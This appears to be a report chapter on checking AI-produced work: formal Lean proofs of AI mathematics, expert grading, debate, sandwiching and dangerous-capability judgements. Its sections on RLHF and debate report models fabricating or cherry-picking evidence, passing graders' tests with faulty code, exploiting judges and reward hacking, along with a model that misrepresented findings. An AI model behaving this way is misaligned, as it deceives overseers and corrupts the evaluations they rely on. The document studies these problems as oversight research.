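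## Checking AI-written mathematics with referees and formal proofs

Mathematicians have the same shortage of reviewers, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave them 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model to check. Unlike reviewers of machine-learning papers, they can write a proof in a form that a computer can check completely. The computer then does the part of a referee's job that usually takes the most time, which is checking whether the proof is correct. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, whether it is new and whether it matters.

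### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof starts with a precise statement of the theorem in a language such as Lean. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that if the natural numbers m and n are even, so is m + n. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The next two lines call this r a for m and b for n. The last line gives a + b as the number that equals m + n when doubled, and a built-in routine does the arithmetic. Lean turns the proof into elementary inferences, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one against fixed logical rules. As long as the kernel has no bugs, it doesn't matter whether a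 person or a model wrote the proof, or how.

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the keyword "sorry" or by adding the missing claim as an axiom, so checkers look for both. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim is harder. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean, and the kernel will accept a proof of the wrong claim. Someone who knows both Lean and the field has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

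Few mathematicians used to write formal proofs. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes the work as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI models can now do most of the writing.

### Navier–Stokes: two proofs of one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can: under a smooth external force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working as a group found the proof 88 hours after the project began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

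Four weeks later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written paper and the Lean code contain different arguments. To bound one function, the paper uses four more derivatives of another function than appear in the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more. In a second passage, both the bound and the method of proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

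A simpler test shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may repair or replace a bad argument along the way, leaving the mistake in the written proof.

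This does little harm if an evaluator only wants to know whether a model can prove a theorem. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper. Lean may never have checked that result, so the paper still needs a referee.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But people had to tell it where to look, and they found checking both versions by hand very time-consuming.

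### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the October manuscripts from that evaluation form 372 groups of related results. The model therefore produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing on roughly 9% of the problems. An average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

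About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some unformalised results could contain errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI promised to correct mistakes quickly and keep the old versions public. It consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel hasn't endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

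Readers found errors at once, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because few of the proofs can have been read carefully so soon. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

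Infobae gave the formalised share as 42% in late November, the same as in October. OpenAI had planned to add more formal proofs, so either it has made little progress or Infobae repeated an old number. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 main results lack a formal proof. At a guess of 20 hours per result, specialists would need about 4,300 hours to check them, a small fraction of the hours spent reviewing for ICML each year.

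The total is manageable, but each proof needs a reader from its own narrow field, and some are barely readable. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A specialist may have to spend hours on such a text to find out whether it is worth checking properly.

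#### Novelty and importance

Formalising every result wouldn't show which ones are new. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices. Scientific American reported that experts who studied the nearly 250-page paper said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade.

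A dispute over credit, which no proof checker could settle, also followed the Navier–Stokes announcement. Two mathematicians working on related problems, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

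Anthropic divided the checking more carefully for a result that came out of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Two of its mathematicians studied the result and how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version, so the human and machine checks could run at the same time.

Judging importance may be harder for the October manuscripts than for famous problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That list would help people judge what they can infer about the model from its successes, and which problems remain hard for it.

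### Proofs that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most extreme case so far. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. He didn't publish a written version, because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Even at two minutes a page, which is far too fast for mathematics, a referee working full-time would need four years to read the draft.

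The review of the Lean files took about a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, in case one had a bug, and ran them on an export of the proof that couldn't execute any malicious code hidden in the original files. It probably helped that the problem is famous and that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement for Mathlib, which reviewers could use for comparison. As far as is known, most of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts had no existing formal statement.

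Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense". The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires a wait that more computing can't shorten. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers a prize.

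The human check took longer and was less conclusive for Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

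Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes that the result matches the official problem in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The official description doesn't accept a proof that a series of approximations has a limit unless the author also establishes certain properties of that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only that the limit exists. If he has described the proof correctly, his objection holds even if the Lean code is sound. Edward Witten, who helped write the problem description, called the proof a "very important milestone", but a result can be important without meeting the conditions of the prize. The physicists have since released the written proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes their assessments as mainly checks that the Lean code agrees with the written claims.

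Mathematicians may want to use AI-written proofs that they don't yet understand. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that an OpenAI proof bore directly on his research, and he doubts that anyone understands it yet (Vedomosti's *FT* (2026)). He can rely on a correct theorem without understanding its proof, but he would have to know why the method works to adapt it to another problem.

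### Problems stated in advance, and proofs graded by hand

An evaluator can do the human part of checking a proof before the models start. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean for 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Lean can confirm a proof without a referee, as long as the formal statement is right. Models get a fixed budget for each problem, and they solved two in the official run. Because the list was fixed beforehand, the result also includes the 66 failures.

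Experts have to grade every attempt at a written proof. In July 2025, three former medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, independently graded an OpenAI model's proofs. They gave it 35 of 42 points, for solving five of the six problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The article gives no grading time. But if each grader spent ten minutes on a proof, the three would need a combined three hours for all six proofs and 500,000 hours for a million attempts in a training run. The mathematician Terence Tao had made a similar point a month earlier: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those".

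Fewer people can grade research-level proofs. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own work for First Proof, a challenge from February 2026. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Problem setters who have already found a solution are well placed to grade, but each can supply only a few such problems.

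### Beyond mathematics

Outside mathematics, formal proof applies best to software. A programmer writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. Unlike tests, which try particular inputs, the proof covers every input that the specification allows. For example, two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Lean's website lists a computer science library and Velvet, a tool for verifying ordinary step-by-step programs.

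The specification has to be right, just like the statement of a theorem. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the output doesn't have to contain the same items as the input. Experts save time only if a specification is much easier to check than the program. That is often true of sorting or encryption, but nobody can write down precisely what makes an app pleasant to use or a legal memo persuasive.

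Empirical science has no equivalent of formal proof because its conclusions depend on facts about the world. A computer can check that a statistical result follows from a table of measurements, but it can't deduce from the table whether a sample was contaminated or a patient took the drug. Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations rather than real fluids. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so OpenAI interprets the result as a breakdown in how the equations model a fluid.

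Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before anyone had a formal proof, because its predictions match experiments extremely well. In the same announcement, OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of "completions of the Standard Model", the current theory of particles and forces. Woit suspects this refers to a simple older theory that disagrees with experiment. Proving such a theory mathematically consistent wouldn't make its predictions more accurate.

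## Grading work that the expert could not have produced

A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a proof that none of them could have found. Most expert work has no such checker, so as models improve, graders will increasingly have to judge work that is better than their own. In some fields this hasn't happened yet. Arnal and colleagues found that blind graders in EuroExec still usually preferred the human expert's answer. In other tasks, such as checking facts online, AI systems are already more accurate than a typical person.

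People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves, so an expert's verdict can still be useful after a model overtakes the expert. How useful it is depends largely on how hard the work is to check.

### When checking is easier than producing

Writing a correct change to a large program can take a long search, while one well-chosen test may be enough to show that the change is wrong. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied how much computing OpenAI's AI code reviewer could use. The reviewer still caught a large share of the known serious faults when it used a small fraction of the computing that the coding model had used. An earlier AI reviewer had found all of these faults and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't cover faults that the earlier reviewer had missed. Cutting the reviewer's computing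 reduced its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by a person.

Checking facts is often harder than stating them. A model can write a sentence about a drug trial in a second, but a reader who wants to confirm it has to find the trial. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters took about 2.4 minutes per sentence and were wrong a quarter of the time. At that speed, one person would need about 72 minutes to check a 30-sentence answer. The raters were online workers who weren't particularly skilled at fact-checking, so professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might not be faster.

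People can usually grade work faster than they can do it. In GDPval, grading took about a quarter as long as doing the work. But grading quickly doesn't show that the grader can find the faults, especially if the work draws on knowledge the grader lacks.

### How verdicts go wrong

Graders can miss errors, reject sound work because it looks unfamiliar, or give too much credit for fluent presentation. Rejections become less trustworthy as models improve, even if the grader gets no worse. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of sound outputs and rejects 70% of flawed ones:

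| Share of the model's outputs that are sound | Share the expert accepts | Share of rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 18% |
| 95% | 87% | 73% |

The expert's grades would shrink a 35-point difference between the two models to 21 points. Statistical methods that use expert grades to correct a model grader's scores would reproduce this error, because they treat the expert as right. Dorner and colleagues also proved that these methods can at most halve the number of expert grades needed when the model grader is no better than the model it grades. Because the expert may be wrong, a rejection of a very strong model's work is a reason to check that work again. The expert will probably also miss more faults in a stronger model's work, because its remaining mistakes tend to be subtler.

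Even specialists sometimes reject correct answers. In the audit of Humanity's Last Exam, some reviewers objected to an answer because they didn't know an old paper that supported it. The clearest measurements come from non-experts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to an AI adviser, which had to argue for an assigned answer. People who started out wrong still rejected the correct answer in about a quarter of the sessions where the adviser argued for it. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started out right, only 49% of their verdicts stayed right.

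### Training on approval

Mistakes like these matter more when developers train models on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people judge a sample of answers and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The main model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the main model can learn to produce it more often.

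In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affected human grading of two small models' work. Graders had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised the graders' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. In one version of the story task, graders accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%. The trained models invented evidence or picked it selectively. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the graders' own simple tests despite being partly wrong.

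In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training setup. In the story task, the model that gave the rewards never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was too short to contain the answer. They reran one version with the full story, a newer model and a few other changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. The effect was also absent when they cut the story short again but kept the newer model, so the first result may have depended on the older model as well. They didn't repeat the human grading.

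Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, but a situation like their faulty setup could arise without any bug. If a task is too hard for the model to solve and for the grader to check, training can reward little except sounding convincing. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

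### A model lists faults and a person decides

AI can also help people grade. In the simplest method, a model reads the output and lists possible faults, and a person checks each one before giving a verdict. The person then only has to confirm a fault, which is usually easier than finding it.

A list that is too long wastes the time it was supposed to save. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to raise a possible fault only when this expression is above zero:

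**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose catching a real fault saves four hours of work and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the time spent checking. If checking takes 15 minutes, the reviewer should mention any fault that has more than a 10% chance of being real. If a specialist needs two hours to check, the threshold rises to 52%. Critiques of research or legal work therefore must be much more accurate than critiques of code to be worth an expert's time.

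OpenAI uses this reviewer on all of its own code changes. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the company's coding agent. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures don't measure accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one to avoid an argument. The reviewer found more serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams might start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

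#### Help that leads people astray

A person working with a strong model can also reach worse verdicts than the model would alone. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for faults in answers, did better than individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than the model alone.

Jain and colleagues got round this by giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. Their fact-checking model searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of ratings that agreed with the most common verdict.

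| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, those where the AI's confidence was 62% or less. The human raters' majority verdict on these was right 71% of the time, and the AI's verdict was right 61% of the time. Judging by the last row, seeing the evidence raised the human figure to about 85%, assuming the AI's verdicts on the other sentences stayed the same.

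The researchers tried ten kinds of help, and the most useful one on the uncertain sentences showed only search results and quotations. When people also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also describes the risk that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation will always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having a rater.

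As the raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping them, and some kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate. An evaluator who introduces such a tool would have to keep comparing graders' accuracy with and without it.

### Two models argue and a person decides

In a *debate*, two copies of a model defend opposite answers over several rounds, and a person reads the arguments and picks a winner. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

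Early results on debate were mixed. Short debates didn't help judges in 2022. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, when everyone had the same information, debate showed no consistent advantage over judges answering directly. This summary comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the largest of the recent experiments discussed here.

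Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19. Each session took about 11 minutes. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who accepted the scientific consensus, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser.

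Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They deliberately included about as many people with a false belief about the topic as with a true one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
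| Group of people voting, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The groups' votes were weighted by the voters' confidence. The changes for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and people with a single adviser could be due to chance. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't improve their verdicts, so the gain from groups came from combining independent votes. Evaluators could also discard low-confidence verdicts. Keeping only those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left only 28% of the verdicts.

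Debate helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than a coin toss. Someone who always accepted Gemini 3 Flash's first answer would have been right 93% of the time. The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in normal use, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which models don't usually do. Researchers developed debate for cases where nobody can assume that the model is honest, and in those cases taking its word isn't safe. For ordinary evaluation, though, a useful aid has to beat trusting the model, and debate with lay judges doesn't do that here.

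Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would make debate cheap enough for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a model as the judge: one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and the judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues call the study the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. They cite another experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Their own results for small models are another reason for caution.

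### Tests with less expert graders

Nobody can measure how well an aid works on questions that no expert can answer, because there is nothing to compare the verdicts with. Researchers therefore use *sandwiching*, named for the model's ability lying between that of non-expert participants and that of experts. They choose questions that the model answers better than the participants do but that experts can settle. The participants judge the model's answers with the aid, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the experts' answers.

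A well-known test from 2022 found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that successful participants may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

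Recchia and colleagues then ran two tests on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. In the first test, 192 people spent about seven minutes per question with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better to accept every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both sides. This half wasn't significantly more accurate overall, but did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

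The second test gave people more time and access to the web. In it, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers written by GPT-4, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. One group also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written too. Experts had confirmed that when the model was wrong, at least one of these points was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group was more accurate than the model's own answers. Research also made both groups more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

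These experiments used old models and people from outside the field. An expert judging a slightly stronger model would probably do better, because an expert knows which sources to trust and which claims are suspicious. But newer models also make fewer mistakes, so it is harder for a grader to be more accurate than someone who simply agrees with the model every time.

#### Combining partial knowledge

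Several specialists may be able to judge work together that none of them could judge alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy from *complementary labels*, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. In the simplest case, each question has *K* possible answers and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. Then:

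**accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions where the model chose the ruled-out answer**

If there are four options and the model chooses the one the expert ruled out 5% of the time, its accuracy is 85%. Reaching the same precision takes a little over three times as many labels as if experts could give the right answer. The method suits questions with a fixed list of options. Experts don't rule out answers at random, so the estimate needs some ordinary expert grades as a check. The method also can't identify most of the individual mistakes.

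It is unclear how much developers use these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is arguably a simple example, but people can also test code by running it.

### Letting outcomes decide

An evaluator can sometimes wait for the result instead of asking an expert to predict it. If a program fails in use, a patient recovers, or a second laboratory gets the same measurement, that outcome is evidence about the work even if nobody understands how the model produced it. For example, Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer approved code changes have needed later bug fixes since OpenAI introduced its reviewer. They give no figures, and better coding models could explain part of the improvement.

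Replicating an experiment takes skill, but it doesn't require the ability to invent the experiment. It can also overturn expert opinion, as in the Stanford studies, where the AI ideas lost their lead once researchers had carried them out. Carrying them out took thousands of hours. AI agents may shorten such projects, but they can't speed up a five-year clinical trial.

Forecasts are easier to score. A model gives the probability of an event, and the evaluator later records whether the event happened. The evaluator needs no knowledge of the subject as long as the question has a clear answer. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average score is better.

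Evaluators need many forecasts because luck affects each one. After 100 independent forecasts of 80%, the share that came true still has a standard error of four percentage points. Asking more questions reduces this error but doesn't shorten the wait for results. If the events are a year away, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the forecasts can be scored. Evaluators can avoid the delay by asking about events that have already happened but took place after the model's training data ends, as long as the model can't look up the answers. SciPredict does something similar with scientific experiments.

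Much expert work has no outcome that shows conclusively whether it was good. A sound business plan can fail because of a recession, and a careless one can succeed. Someone also has to decide beforehand what will count as success, which is difficult when people disagree about what the work is for. And evaluators can't wait for the outcome when a mistake could kill people.

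## Expert judgement in decisions about dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, developers have to decide whether it could help someone cause mass harm. They set in advance *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

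### From test scores to a verdict

Automated tests usually come first, because developers can run them on several versions of a model during training. Experts then *red-team* the model, meaning they try to get dangerous help from it and rate what they get. In an *uplift trial*, some people do a task with the model and others without it, and evaluators compare the results. Finally, the developer weighs the evidence in a written judgement and publishes it in a *system card*, a report released with the model. In practice these steps overlap. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the judgement.

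Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September reports that the automated tests were largely inconclusive for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.22 for the average expert. Anthropic plans to drop a third test, whose automatic scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't. Anthropic concluded only that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold, and it applies the safeguards as if the model had.

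One test for CB-2 requires predictions and designs based on unfamiliar biological data. Mythos 5.1 roughly matched the best of 57 skilled people, who had two to three hours each. This may understate the model's ability, because models often do better with a larger budget, and its allowance of a million tokens (short pieces of text) costs about $50, compared with several hundred dollars for a specialist's time on the same task. But Anthropic treats the test as an early warning, since good results on a computer are only one part of a long project.

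The verdict on CB-2 therefore depended mainly on human judgement. Three chemists rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours the panel worked. A group of three chemists can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten qualified chemists would give a model the top rating, a group of three would include none of them 73% of the time.

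Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, ran a 16-hour planning exercise for Anthropic with five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models. Each team planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

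This result seems to point towards CB-2, which is about whether a model can replace specialists. Anthropic's argument that the model falls short of CB-2 relies on faults that people found while using it. The model rarely produced new ideas, whatever the prompt. It reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it, and it sometimes misrepresented earlier findings. People who knew the field tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. The experts in the planning exercise also weren't necessarily world leaders, so matching them is a lower standard than CB-2. Both points support Anthropic's conclusion, but five teams are too few to show how much of the specialists' advantage is left.

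Most testers used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, so that it wouldn't refuse their requests. That version's weaknesses may have been worse than the final model's, and Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model treats it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had also relied on a comparison in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5.

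Comparing a new model with an old one saves expert time and is reasonable when the two are similar. However, any mistake in the first verdict carries over to the second, and a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. The starting point was already uncertain, since in June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated definition of the threshold for novel weapons.

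### A laboratory trial and its dates

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps a real person, which is what developers most want to know. In April 2026, Anthropic included two of them in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both credible and heavily improved by the model, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. However, the graders judged only written plans, and a novice who can write one may still fail in the laboratory.

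Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group (about four of 77 people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five of 76) achieved. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

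Too few people finished for the trial to detect even a fairly large effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet to six in favour of AI, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 630 novices, four times as many as they had. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, which could still matter if many people tried.

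The trial ran from June to August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. That isn't slow for a randomised trial, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it more than tripled between the middle of the trial and its publication, and would have grown about elevenfold by the release of Opus 5.5. Time horizons mostly describe software work, so these figures don't measure how much better newer models are at helping in a laboratory. But with growth this fast, a null result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

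A larger trial would have taken more laboratory space and supervision, and probably more time. Developers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready for each new model. They would still need new volunteers each time, because people who have practised the tasks are no longer novices. The fieldwork alone would be hard to fit into a three-week gap between releases, like the one between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

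### When a high score can't show that a model is safe

A benchmark can rule out a danger only while models fail it. If causing harm requires an ability that a model clearly lacks on a fair test, the model probably can't help much. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the real task may be much harder than the test. Once models saturate the test, developers have to write a harder one or rely on judgement.

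In tests of whether models can automate AI research, Anthropic's recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of the automated tasks, and Anthropic didn't run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. The most important evidence was the experience of its staff, who had used the model in their daily work and didn't think it came close to replacing them. In February, Anthropic had asked 16 of its researchers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level colleague, and they said no. In the post *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic is "going on vibes" now that these tests are saturated.

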